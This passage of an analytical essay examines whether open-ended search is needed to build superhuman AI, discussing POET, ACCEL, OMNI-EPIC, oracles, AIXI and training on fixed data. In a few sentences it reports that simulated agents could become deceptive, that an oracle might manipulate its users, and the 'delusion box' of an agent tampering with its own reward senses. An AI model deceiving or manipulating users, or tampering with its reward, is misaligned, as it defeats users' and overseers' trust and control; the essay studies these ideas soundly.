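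Next they tried a direct curriculum, which started on level ground and gradually made the obstacles harder, toward those of the target course. It often solved the easiest group of targets but fell well short on the harder groups. Finally, they ran POET without transfers, and it solved none of the courses in the hardest group, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. The full version of POET checked about 19,000 times per run whether an agent from another course could do better, and found one that could in about half of those checks.

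This is good evidence that an agent can fail on a hard course because it lacks a skill it would have picked up on a different one. It is weaker evidence that aiming at a target fails in general. Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved, and any search looks good on targets it has already hit. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a course that someone picks beforehand. The comparison with the direct curriculum also favors POET because the curriculum got only as much training as the chain of courses that led POET to the target, which excludes POET's training on branches that didn't lead there.

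*Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, acknowledged that the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimization. A different team, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, then showed in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) that much of POET's machinery was unnecessary for producing hard courses. Their system, ACCEL, trains a single agent, with no transfers and no bonus for novelty. It makes small changes to courses and keeps those with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. ACCEL has to estimate this gap because the best possible score is unknown. Regret is zero on courses that are impossible or that the agent has mastered, so ACCEL favors courses at the edge of what the agent can do.

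ACCEL produced and solved courses about as hard as POET's with less than 0.5% of the simulated steps POET used. But its agent solved only 12% of a varied set of extremely hard courses, and it did poorly on courses copied from POET. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that POET aims to train specialists for single courses, while ACCEL aims to train one generalist. They also think larger worlds may need an explicit push for diversity.

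ACCEL still generates its own training courses, so its results support Clune's view that generated environments are valuable. But they cast doubt on whether a search has to branch out in many directions to get the benefit. ACCEL even has an objective, though it changes. Neither experiment settles whether general intelligence, as opposed to walking, needs an open-ended search.

### Fixed worlds and "Darwin Complete" ones

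Clune thinks self-play can't be enough, because only the opponent improves while the rest of the world stays the same. No amount of Go will teach an agent to drive, write poetry or do science, because the game doesn't require those skills or let players practice them.

This is convincing for Go, but the problem there is that the world is narrow, not that it is fixed. The laws of physics haven't changed since life began, yet organisms have kept evolving new ways to live because they create opportunities for each other, as trees did for giraffes. Clune grants that the difference between growing up in many learning environments and growing up in one complicated one may just be a matter of wording. So a single world might be enough if it were rich enough. Supporters of the "Reward is Enough" hypothesis (Silver and colleagues, 2021) would say roughly the same. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended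 Intelligence* (2026), which lists the hypothesis among the views opposed to its own, summarizes it as the idea that intelligence emerges solely from maximizing complex rewards.

As a remedy, Clune proposes a more expressive way to describe environments. POET describes a course with a handful of numbers, such as the width of the gaps, so it could never generate a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. Clune calls a way of describing environments "Darwin Complete" if it can express any possible learning environment. The name plays on "Turing complete", which describes a system that can carry out any computation.

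One candidate is the generative teaching network, a neural network that produces training data for another network. Some neural networks are Turing complete, so in principle a network of this kind could generate anything from labeled pictures to a virtual world. In an early test, one produced training images for a network learning to recognize handwritten digits. The images were unrecognizable to people, yet the network learned from them four times faster than from real digits. The result shows how powerful generated data can be, but it provides little evidence about open-ended search because the test had a fixed target.

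A later attempt, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), which Clune also worked on, uses computer code to create environments. Given an archive of earlier successes and failures, a language model proposed a task that was new and neither too easy nor too hard. A language model then wrote a Python program for the simulated world and its reward, and another check rejected tasks that were too similar to old ones. A simulated robot trained on the remaining tasks. Since Python is Turing complete, the method could in principle create any environment that a computer can simulate. In their experiments, Faldor and colleagues limited it to one physics simulator and a robot with six possible actions, and they describe this as a first step.

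If an encoding can express every environment, nearly all of the environments it can express are useless. Faldor and colleagues warn that searching through them may be intractable and could produce trivial, redundant or overly complicated tasks forever. Clune raised the same concern in 2019 and suggested restricting the generator to worlds with realistic physics. That would make the search easier, but the encoding would no longer be Darwin Complete. OMNI-EPIC makes a similar compromise by using a language model to steer the search toward tasks that people would find interesting, based on what people have written.

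### How much does Clune claim?

Clune slightly favors his own approach, but he says his main goal is to get researchers to notice a neglected path, not to show that one path is better or faster. He argues that even someone who gives it a 1% to 5% chance of producing general AI first should want a corresponding share of research money to go to it. He thinks the lack of computing power in 2019 favored the manual path, and that he would be much more confident in his own if vastly more computing power became available overnight.

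The line between the two paths is also unclear. Clune accepts that the manual path might need only a few simple parts, and that a machine could learn the rest. He would count that as a success for his approach, since an AI-generating algorithm also needs some hand-chosen parts. This makes it hard to say what evidence would count against his proposal. For example, people designed the architectures of today's language models, but the models learn most of their abilities from data.

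Clune explicitly distinguishes AI-generating algorithms from open-ended ones. Someone could give an AI-generating algorithm the goal of passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. The algorithm would stop as soon as it produced a general AI, having met its goal. An open-ended program, such as one that kept inventing new music, might never produce a general AI. Hughes and colleagues accept this reasoning and conclude that an AI-generating algorithm "need not be open-ended" by their definition.

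This seems to conflict with Clune's case against aiming at a target, since an algorithm that used the Turing test as its reward would get no signal to follow, like the breeder with the bacteria. But the test could instead be a stopping rule. The algorithm would explore widely without trying to pass, and someone would check its agents from time to time and switch it off when one passed. Such a search might look open-ended for as long as it ran. Clune's example shows that the search doesn't have to be endless, though he still expects that a successful one will have to wander.

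The example also doesn't refute the definitional claim. A machine can pass for a person without outperforming everyone, so a search that stops at such a machine doesn't show that a superhuman AI could do without open-endedness.

### The argument from evolution

Clune's boldest claim is that learning as much as possible is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already done it. This precedent is an advantage over the manual path, which had no comparable success.

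Evolution's success shows that its process can produce general intelligence, but not that engineers would need the same process to build one. Before balloons and airplanes, every large thing that flew under its own power had flapping wings, yet flapping turned out to be only one of several ways to fly.

Evolution also may not show that an AI-generating algorithm is practical. It had a planet and billions of years. Clune calls the computation involved unfathomable, and he is betting that researchers can find evolution's essential ingredients and leave out the rest, but nobody knows yet which ingredients are essential. We also can't tell from one success how often evolution produces intelligent life, because anyone able to ask lives on a planet where it did, however rare such planets may be.

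A defender of the construction claim can reply that there are examples besides evolution. Hughes and colleagues credit open-ended systems with producing culture and technology as well as life and the brain, and *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) attributes human knowledge and civilization to open-ended innovation. Every process known to have produced general intelligence, or to have taken it far beyond what one person could manage alone, seems to have been open-ended. The reply also covers the manual path, because the scientists who look for the parts of an intelligent machine are themselves part of an open-ended process, and they often find parts while working on something else. If they succeed, an open-ended process will have built general AI.

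This is a good reply, but it applies to far more than AI. If human science counts as the process, then an open-ended process also built the bicycle and the pocket calculator, and the construction claim gives no guidance on how to build an AI. To be useful, the claim has to be about the algorithm that produces the AI, not the civilization around it. The history of life and culture doesn't establish that version of the claim.

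Someone who knew only this record could still reasonably bet on the kind of method that has worked before. But the successes are not independent, because evolution produced the brains that produced culture. The alternatives have also had only decades to succeed, while evolution had billions of years.

### The case for keeping people involved

Some critics of the fastest-route claim also want to build superintelligence. Weston and Foerster (2025) argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that autonomous self-improvement is neither the fastest nor the safest way to get there. Both work at Meta, and Foerster also helped develop ACCEL. They propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI systems specifically to do AI research with people.

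Weston and Foerster expect people and AI working together to find the next big advance in AI sooner. Big advances so far have tended to combine new data with a new method, as when the neural network AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures. Human researchers found each of these combinations only after much effort and many dead ends. People and AI systems are currently good at different things, and AI is not yet ready to do the whole job alone. Weston and Foerster recommend creating new tests of how well AI helps with choosing problems, designing experiments and analyzing errors, then training AI in those skills. They note that AI got better at coding once developers worked on coding in particular.

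Weston and Foerster report no experiment, and their coding example doesn't fully support their argument. It suggests that AI would get better at collaborating if developers trained it to collaborate, but AI would presumably also get better at working alone if they trained it for that. Settling the question of speed would require giving both approaches similar resources and comparing their progress. The argument should also weaken as AI overtakes people in more and more areas, which Weston and Foerster themselves expect, because adding a human researcher would then help less.

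Weston and Foerster object to autonomy, which is different from open-endedness. A team of people and AI systems that keeps making discoveries could easily be open-ended, and Hughes and colleagues discuss joint human-AI systems of this kind. If Weston and Foerster are right, Recursive, the startup Clune co-founded, is wrong to call self-improving AI the fastest path, but the fastest path could still be open-ended.

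On safety, Weston and Foerster worry that an autonomous system might pursue a version of "solving AI" that leaves out what people need. Involving people at every step gives them more chances to notice this and change course. Clune took largely the same view in 2019. He wrote that building AI piece by piece is probably safer, because the builders understand more of what they have made, and he thought an AI-generating algorithm more likely to produce a sudden jump in ability. He also warned that agents competing to survive in a simulated world could become deceptive and violent, because those traits help them win.

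Weston and Foerster write that successful co-improvement, like autonomous self-improvement, would lead to a superintelligence that can improve itself. People would have more influence over what that superintelligence was like at first, but Weston and Foerster don't explain how people would keep that influence once it no longer needed their help.

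## Is a superhuman AI open-ended by definition?

Clune's case for open-ended search concerns how to build an intelligent system. The definitional claim concerns the finished system, however its makers built it. Hughes and colleagues argue for it in two sentences of their introduction. Written out in full, the argument needs more steps than that:

1. People and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
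2. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
3. Gaining new knowledge is one of those tasks.
4. Nothing can do that task better than people without being open-ended itself.
5. Therefore, a superhuman AI is open-ended.

They state the premise about human invention, the definition of superhuman AI and the conclusion, but not the other two steps their argument needs.

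The formal definition of open-endedness concerns what a system produces, not how it works inside. A system that kept making discoveries, each of which helped people understand the later ones, would more or less meet that definition even if it gained knowledge differently from people, so that possibility does little to weaken the fourth step. The argument depends mostly on whether gaining knowledge is one of the tasks at all.

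### A theorem prover that never chooses a problem

Suppose a laboratory trains an AI to prove mathematical theorems and then freezes it, so that it learns nothing more and keeps no memory between problems. When someone types in a statement that a mathematician could prove or disprove, the AI does so faster than any mathematician could. It never suggests a problem, and it does nothing unless asked.

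Suppose a mathematics student reads an AI prover's proofs as they come out. If people ask it to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, then that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on, she can soon predict every proof, so the series fails the novelty condition. If leading mathematicians choose problems that each draw on ideas from earlier proofs, the proofs may keep getting harder to predict, while the earlier ones help her with the later ones. Whether the same prover looks open-ended therefore depends on the problems it is given.

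This suggests that the open-endedness comes from the mathematicians. If the student had her own copy of the prover, she could run it to predict each proof exactly once she knew the problem. She still couldn't predict which problem the mathematicians would choose next, so all the remaining novelty would come from them. The prover would also stop without the mathematicians, who would continue without it, though more slowly.

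But the mathematicians could not produce this series of proofs alone. With the prover's help, they can move on to questions they might otherwise have reached in a century or never. It is therefore most natural to call the mathematicians and the prover open-ended together. Hughes and colleagues discuss such joint systems, in which people and AI build on each other's knowledge. Their definition also supports this reading, because under it an observer cannot intervene in the system. Mathematicians who choose the problems are intervening, so they are part of the system, and the observer has to be someone else, such as the student.

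A defender of the definitional claim can object that hard proofs require invention. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on branches of mathematics that did not exist in Fermat's time. A prover that started from what Fermat knew would have to invent something comparable and choose many smaller problems for itself. So a frozen system can still explore while it works. But the exploring ends when the proof is complete, so the prover is at most finitely open-ended, and only while it works on that problem.

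AlphaGo is a similar case. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because of the new strategies it developed during training. Once training stops, it develops no new strategies, yet the finished player is still superhuman at Go. Someone could treat its individual games as the artifacts instead, but they don't argue that the games would stay novel. So in their leading example, the open-ended system is the process that produced the superhuman player. That supports the claim that building superhuman AI requires open-endedness better than the claim that superhuman AI is open-ended by definition.

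### From theorems to everything else

The prover is superhuman in only one field, so it can't refute a claim about general superhuman AI. A closer test is a frozen system that answers questions in every field better than any person, but never asks any. Researchers use the term "oracle" for a system that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. In Google DeepMind's June 2026 report *From AGI to ASI*, Tim Genewein and colleagues consider a superintelligent oracle possible in theory. They warn, however, that it might still have an incentive to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

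It is much harder to stop an oracle from being open-ended, because it can also answer the question "What should we investigate next?" A few lines of code could ask the oracle that question, have it investigate whatever it suggested, save the results and repeat.

The oracle would supply nearly all the ingenuity in this loop, so even if it is not open-ended on its own, it could easily become part of an open-ended system. This assumes that the oracle is good at choosing what to investigate. Whether a superhuman AI has to be good at that depends on what "superhuman" means.

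### Better than whom, and at what?

Hughes and colleagues take the term "superhuman" from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), where it means outperforming every individual person. On that paper's scale, a general system must handle "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. That comes close to requiring invention but doesn't quite, because a student can gain a new skill by learning the calculus that Newton and Leibniz invented.

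Two other features of the scale weaken the argument. First, it rates a system by the level it reaches on most tasks, so a system could in principle rank as superhuman while choosing research problems badly. Second, Morris and colleagues rate systems by what they could do, even if nobody uses them, whereas Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by what a system produces. A superhuman oracle that nobody consults would therefore not be open-ended, because it would produce nothing.

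Hughes and colleagues point to the knowledge that individuals and societies accumulate, but societies built up most of it over many generations. An AI could beat every individual at every task an individual can do and still not match what a scientific community does in a century.

*From AGI to ASI* closes much of this gap. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both this paper and the earlier scale, but this paper compares AI with organizations. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer.

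A group that large is about the size of a research field. In ten years, a field invents instruments, methods and new specialties, so an AI that outdoes it must invent as well. This definition therefore clearly includes gaining knowledge among the tasks. But it requires only about ten years' worth of invention, on a problem that someone else has chosen, so it doesn't require the AI to keep inventing endlessly.

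Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes almost no difference. The frozen prover fails this test because it does far better when mathematicians choose its problems. Genewein and colleagues prefer the comparison with expert groups, partly because the obsolescence test may be much harder to pass. They also warn that the test is misleading, since an AI would still need people in order to produce things that people find worthwhile.

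| Definition | The AI has to outperform | Does it have to invent? |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Every individual, on a wide range of tasks | Only if invention is in the range |
| Morris and colleagues | Every individual, on most non-physical tasks | It has to learn new skills, but not necessarily invent |
| *From AGI to ASI*, main definition | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, on virtually all tasks | Yes, but not endlessly |
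| *From AGI to ASI*, "human obsolescence" | The same AI with a large group of people added (it has to do about as well) | Yes, and it has to choose problems about as well as people could |

Nick Bostrom's older definition describes an intellect that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). It doesn't mention open-endedness either, though research is presumably one of those domains.

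The argument works better as the definition of "superhuman" gets more demanding, but it also becomes less informative. If an AI has to out-invent a whole research field to qualify as superhuman, then a superhuman AI is inventive by definition. Jiang and colleagues' argument has the same problem, because their definition of general intelligence already included continual improvement. An AI could replace people in most jobs, or help someone build a weapon, without meeting such a definition.

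### Is the theoretical ideal open-ended?

*From AGI to ASI* places all these systems on a continuum that ends in Universal AI, an idealized agent more intelligent than any real machine could be. If every superintelligence had to be open-ended, we would expect Universal AI to be open-ended too.

The continuum comes from the Legg-Hutter score, which Legg and Marcus Hutter devised as a general measure of intelligence. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could simulate:

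Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment together with its rewards, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Universal AI, also called AIXI, is the agent with the highest possible score.

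AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment it might be in, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. After each observation, it updates these probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it explores whenever what it might learn is likely to increase its later reward. It stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so real programs can only approximate AIXI.

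Suppose AIXI is in a room with two buttons, one that always gives a reward and one that never does. We would expect it to try both, then press the rewarding one forever. An observer could soon predict every press, so AIXI would not be open-ended there. If AIXI were instead rewarded only for theorems that mathematicians found surprising and instructive, it would have a reason to keep producing new ideas as long as the mathematicians could learn from them.

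So even the most intelligent agent possible, by this measure, is open-ended in some environments and not in others. Being open-ended is also different from never ceasing to learn. AIXI keeps learning throughout its life and can still end up in a routine, while the frozen prover learns nothing and can keep surprising people if they give it good problems.

Even in the real world, which is much richer than a room with two buttons, an agent may find one reliable source of reward and stick to it. Genewein and colleagues mention the "delusion box", a thought experiment in which an agent tampers with its own senses so that it always seems to receive the maximum reward. They contrast this with a knowledge-seeking agent, which is rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty. Such an agent would lose interest in the buttons and the delusion box once it understood how they worked. It comes much closer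 to being open-ended by nature, although in a small enough world it would also run out of things to learn. Whether a very intelligent agent keeps inventing therefore depends on its goals and surroundings as well as its intelligence.

### Four routes to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, and developers could follow them at the same time. The paper does not state that any of them requires open-endedness, though it mentions the concept.

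The most familiar route to superhuman AI is scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models. Hughes and colleagues doubt that scaling on passively collected data will be enough. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether scaling up "open-ended search and self-improvement processes" would be enough. They also argue more simply that millions of human-level AIs, each running much faster than a person, would surely amount to a superintelligence. They don't mention open-endedness in this argument, but they may assume it. If each AI is as inventive as a person, a large society of them could presumably be open-ended in the way human society is.

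Another route is a change in the basic methods of AI, such as a new kind of network or a new way to train it. Genewein and colleagues think such changes are nearly impossible to predict, so nobody can say whether they would involve open-endedness. In a third route, many human-level AIs form companies or markets and divide up the work. Such a group could keep inventing new specialties, but it could also simply get very good at solving the problems people give it.

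Recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, is the route most like an open-ended process. The improvements might come from better code, useful data produced by earlier systems, or a division of labor that frees up resources for further specialization. Genewein and colleagues count POET, the system of evolving obstacle courses, as an existing example of a weak improvement loop. But they also say that recursive improvement might fizzle out quickly. If it did so only after producing a superintelligence, a finite process would have been enough.

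Genewein and colleagues come closest to saying that superhuman AI is open-ended by definition when they discuss creativity. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas, and creating a new space. AlphaGo's most famous move astonished expert commentators but came from exploring the existing space of Go, whereas relativity created a new space. Genewein and colleagues suggest that creativity on the scale of relativity "may be the hallmark requirement of ASI". They quote Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who proposed testing whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity.

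That is a very demanding test, but an AI could pass it once and never have another idea as good. Genewein and colleagues also allow for a superintelligence that couldn't pass it. They discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human ideas cannot form fundamentally new concepts. If the hypothesis is true, they write, individual AIs might stay near human level, but a large enough group of them might still be superintelligent. The group would outperform people through speed, memory and numbers, using concepts people already had.

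### When people can no longer learn from it

The definitional claim also needs a specified observer, and Hughes and colleagues mostly seem to mean a human one. In their abstract, they introduce open-endedness "with respect to a human observer" and then describe "such open-endedness" as essential to any superhuman AI. In their conclusion, they call for systems that produce novel and learnable artifacts "for a human observer".

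This creates a problem because a system can stop counting as open-ended when it becomes too advanced for people to learn from, even though it is no less capable. Hughes and colleagues write that people may stop understanding a system's artifacts as they get more complex, and that such a system "would no longer be open-ended for human observers".

For example, suppose two AI systems design medicines. Pharmacologists can follow the reasoning behind the first system's designs, and each design helps them anticipate the next. The second system's medicines cure more people, but nobody can see why they work, and studying a hundred of them doesn't help anyone anticipate the next. Only the first system is open-ended to the pharmacologists, even though the second designs better medicines. If a system like the second outperformed people in every field, it would be superhuman by any definition in the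 table above, but not open-ended to people.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, defines it as outperforming collective human expertise and as "by definition unpredictable by us". This definition fits the second system better, and resembles the novelty condition without the learnability condition.

Hughes and colleagues could answer that teaching is also a task. An AI that was better than people at virtually everything would be a better teacher than any person, and could help pharmacologists understand designs they would never have worked out alone. Human understanding might therefore keep up for longer than the example suggests. But even a perfect teacher can't get a student to understand more than her mind can hold, just as no teacher could explain aircraft design to a mouse. The AI also might not teach if nobody has asked it to, or if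 its makers have trained it only to get results.

They could also choose a different observer. Hughes and colleagues note that a superhuman AI may have a better memory than people, and so might still find itself open-ended after people no longer do. The second system might then be open-ended to itself, or to another AI. The example would no longer count against the definitional claim, but the claim would be much weaker, because it would no longer imply that people could learn anything from a superhuman AI, which is what Hughes and colleagues most want from one.

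### A description or a recommendation?

"Essential" can describe what something must have to be what it is, as three sides are essential to a triangle. People also use the word to recommend something, as when a doctor calls rest essential. The statement that open-endedness "must be a property" of superhuman AI reads like a description, but the passages about human understanding read like recommendations. Hughes and colleagues write that any open-ended system "we want to build" should be able to help human observers keep up with it, and they treat solving this problem as part of the minimum specification for such a system. They would not need to specify this if every superhuman AI had the ability automatically.

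The most favorable reading treats the claim as both a description and a recommendation. The description is that an AI that surpasses human civilization at gaining knowledge, and not only at solving the problems it is given, must be able to keep producing things that some capable observer finds new and can learn from. The recommendation is that developers should build such an AI so that people are among those observers, because otherwise people could neither oversee it nor learn much from it.

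This reading fits most of what Hughes and colleagues wrote, and both halves are plausible. But it means dropping the word "any" from their claim that open-endedness is a property of any superhuman AI, at least for human observers. It also leaves out an oracle that answers every question better than a person could but doesn't ask its own. If developers built that oracle first, it could transform science and the economy without being open-ended. It would become open-ended once someone added the few lines of code that let it choose its own questions.

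## Can learning from a fixed body of data produce superhuman AI?

The usual way to build a general AI system is to train a large model on an enormous collection of text. Hughes and colleagues argue that a collection gathered in advance won't be enough for superhuman AI. This argument is their main support for the construction claim, because training on a fixed collection is the best-known alternative to an open-ended process.

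### The argument, step by step

Suppose a developer trains a model on every recipe published before 2020. The model learns which ingredients go together and how long things take to cook, and then writes recipes of its own. A food writer reads them as they come out. Applied to her, the argument goes like this:

1. The model has learned the patterns in the recipes it trained on.
2. If a model could learn these patterns, an observer with enough time and memory could learn them too.
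3. Once she has learned them, she stops being surprised. She still can't tell whether the next recipe will be a soup or a cake, but that is chance, like the dots on a noisy television. No later recipe is harder to predict, on average, than the ones before it.
4. The model therefore fails the novelty condition, so it is not open-ended to her.
5. If every superhuman AI must be open-ended, this model is not one.

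Hughes and colleagues think a dataset that could teach a model to make discoveries might exist, but that people are unlikely to be able to collect it efficiently in advance, because each discovery depends on the ones before it.

The conclusion that the model isn't superhuman depends on the claim that superhuman AI is open-ended by definition. That claim fails for an oracle that never asks a question, which could be superhuman without being open-ended. So even proving that a model is not open-ended would not settle how capable it is.

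### Who could learn the whole dataset?

The food writer might learn everything in a collection of recipes, but nobody could do this with a leading language model's training data. Developers train these models on trillions of words, while someone who read 250 words a minute, twelve hours a day, for eighty years would get through about five billion.

Hughes and colleagues accept that a model can look open-ended to people for this reason, but they argue that its limits become visible in narrower subjects, such as planning tasks. The studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024, so the models tested are now several generations old.

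A copy of the model would be a better observer, since it has learned exactly the same patterns. But knowing the rules a system follows doesn't mean knowing what they produce, just as someone who can multiply still has to work out the product of two thirty-digit numbers. Current models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a copy might have to go through the same reasoning to predict the conclusion. Whether the copy is surprised therefore depends on how much computing it can do before predicting, which the definition of open-endedness doesn't limit.

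The argument also depends on the model imitating its training data, because the observer has learned the patterns in that data but has to predict what the model produces. AlphaGo's developers first trained it to imitate human games and then had it play against itself. Someone who had memorized all of those human games would not have expected its strangest moves. Developers of leading language models also add reinforcement learning after the imitation stage, so the argument applies directly only to a model that has not yet had reinforcement learning.

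### New results from old material

Even a fixed body of data can contain the facts needed for a discovery that nobody has made. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to unusually thick blood, while others reported that fish oil made blood thinner. The two groups of papers did not cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and, using only published work, suggested fish oil as a treatment. A later trial found that it helped some patients.

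Mathematics is the extreme case of getting new knowledge from a fixed starting point. The standard axioms fit on a page, and nearly all theorems follow from them. A theorem adds nothing the axioms didn't already imply, but it can still be new to people because they can't see all the consequences of the axioms at once.

Hughes and colleagues concede much of this, granting that a model's context, the text it has to work with, "breaks the logic" of the argument if something external can check the results. Mathematics has such a check in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, which comes with a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it.

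A result from May 2026 shows that a model can make a mathematical discovery by recombining existing ideas. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample by using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Nobody had managed to combine the ideas this way in eighty years. Experts could also learn from the result, and human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

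Ding and Wang (2026) raise a harder version of the objection in *Grounded Scaling*. They argue that a perfect imitator of human text inherits human concepts and will not go beyond them unless something in its design pushes it further. *From AGI to ASI* discusses a similar "abstraction barrier." Ding and Wang also think the shortage of data is really a shortage of evidence. A model can write as much text as anyone wants, but it can't confirm that the text is true without contact with the world, such as checking whether a shipment arrived.

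This is a more convincing limit than running out of text, though it is much weaker in mathematics, where a program can check the work. It is also a reason to expect uneven progress. A model might get very far in fields where a computer can check an answer in seconds, but much less far in medicine, where a single trial can take years. Ding and Wang work at Alibaba, and the evidence they recommend comes from commercial supply networks, which are Alibaba's business.

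### Does a learner have to find its own data?

Jiang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which an agent produces its own experience by acting. If developers build a simulated world once and never change it, it limits the agent much as a fixed dataset would, because exploring only affects which of the world's possible experiences the agent has, and in what order. An assistant that learns to shop in a simulation of the web can't practice on a kind of website that the simulation leaves out.

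Letting the assistant loose on the real web isn't enough either. Jiang and colleagues imagine an assistant that finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, so its developers collect more data about Amazon and retrain it on that data. It gets better at using Amazon, visits even more often, and eventually never looks anywhere else, although other shops have better prices. They call this the bootstrap problem. The assistant gets stuck at settings θ* that satisfy:

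θ* = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)} [L(Z, θ)]

Here D(θ*) is the data the assistant gathers when it behaves according to θ*, Z is an example from that data, and L is the assistant's error on that example. The equation describes an assistant that already fits the data its own behavior produces as well as it can, so retraining changes nothing. To get out of this state, a learner has to look for data on which it does badly, which Jiang and colleagues call active collection.

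The bootstrap problem is real, and it shows that new data isn't valuable just because it is new. But their claim that general intelligence requires open-ended exploration needs more support than they give it. They argue that a learner that explores less cannot be expected to gain more abilities than one that explores more. This only compares the two learners, and doesn't show that the one that explores less will stay below human level.

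Their comparison between a fixed simulator and a fixed dataset also goes too far. The rules of Go never change, but a program playing against itself can generate an enormous number of new games. AlphaZero became superhuman in this fixed world. Lean's rules are fixed too, but people can prove endlessly many theorems with them. A fixed world limits the kinds of things an agent can learn, but the agent may never run out of things of those kinds to learn. In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues concede, much as Clune does, that one universal environment could contain all the others.

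Jiang and colleagues also allow people to do some of the exploring. If an AI assistant is bad at song lyrics, for example, its developers might use a program to collect lyrics for the next round of training. On this reading, AI companies already explore whenever they find a weakness in one model and gather data to fix it in the next. This makes the claim that exploration is necessary easier to believe, but the claim no longer rules out very much.

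Some evidence suggests that the choice of data matters a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, while switching from the oldest model designs and training methods to the newest helped only as much as a 3.7-fold increase. This supports Jiang and colleagues' view that researchers should give data more attention. But people made the improvements to the data, by collecting more widely and filtering better, and each dataset was fixed by the time a model trained on it.

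### Could anyone collect the data beforehand?

Any superhuman AI will have learned from some total amount of data by the time it exists, so a sufficient dataset must be possible. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect it in advance, because they see open-endedness as an "experiential" process in which a system has to keep adapting to what it has already produced and to what its observers have come to believe. The records from which a system might learn this are also poor, since people rarely write a neat and complete account of how an idea developed. A published paper usually describes the experiment that worked and leaves out most of the ones that failed.

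They contrast this with the scientific method, in which people form a hypothesis, test it against evidence, and record what they learned before trying the next one. A chemist can't decide on her hundredth experiment until she has seen the results of many earlier ones. If she had to list all hundred in advance, most of the later ones would probably be useless.

This is a strong argument that nobody can collect the results of future discoveries, but a weaker one that nobody can collect data that would teach a model how to discover things. Medical students learn diagnosis from old cases, then use that skill on new patients. In the same way, a model trained on a fixed body of past research might learn how to choose a good experiment, then apply that skill to new results as they arrive in its context.

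In practice, the training data also changes. Developers periodically retrain their models on new data, which includes conversations with earlier models and things those models helped to make. Some researchers worry that this will lead to "model collapse", in which models get worse by learning from the output of other models. Hughes and colleagues see retraining on new data as an opportunity, because a model that chose and checked its own data could keep improving. But if retraining counts, the argument about fixed data applies only to a single version of a model. The developers, their users and a series of models might together form an open-ended system, even if no version is open-ended on its own.

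### Did progress reach a plateau?

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues predicted that improvement from training on passive data "by scaling alone will soon plateau". They call data passive when the model plays no part in choosing what is collected. They gave no date or measure for the plateau, but laboratories have since published figures that help to check the prediction.

The first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The standard measure of how well it does this is:

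log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". We do the same for every other token in a test text, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A lower average means better predictions.

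In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published these figures for the company's models. The table takes them from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each figure into the probability the model typically gave the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
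| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

For a while, the prediction looked quite good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger. At the end of 2025, one could have concluded that pretraining at OpenAI was near a plateau and that nearly all progress came from later stages of training.

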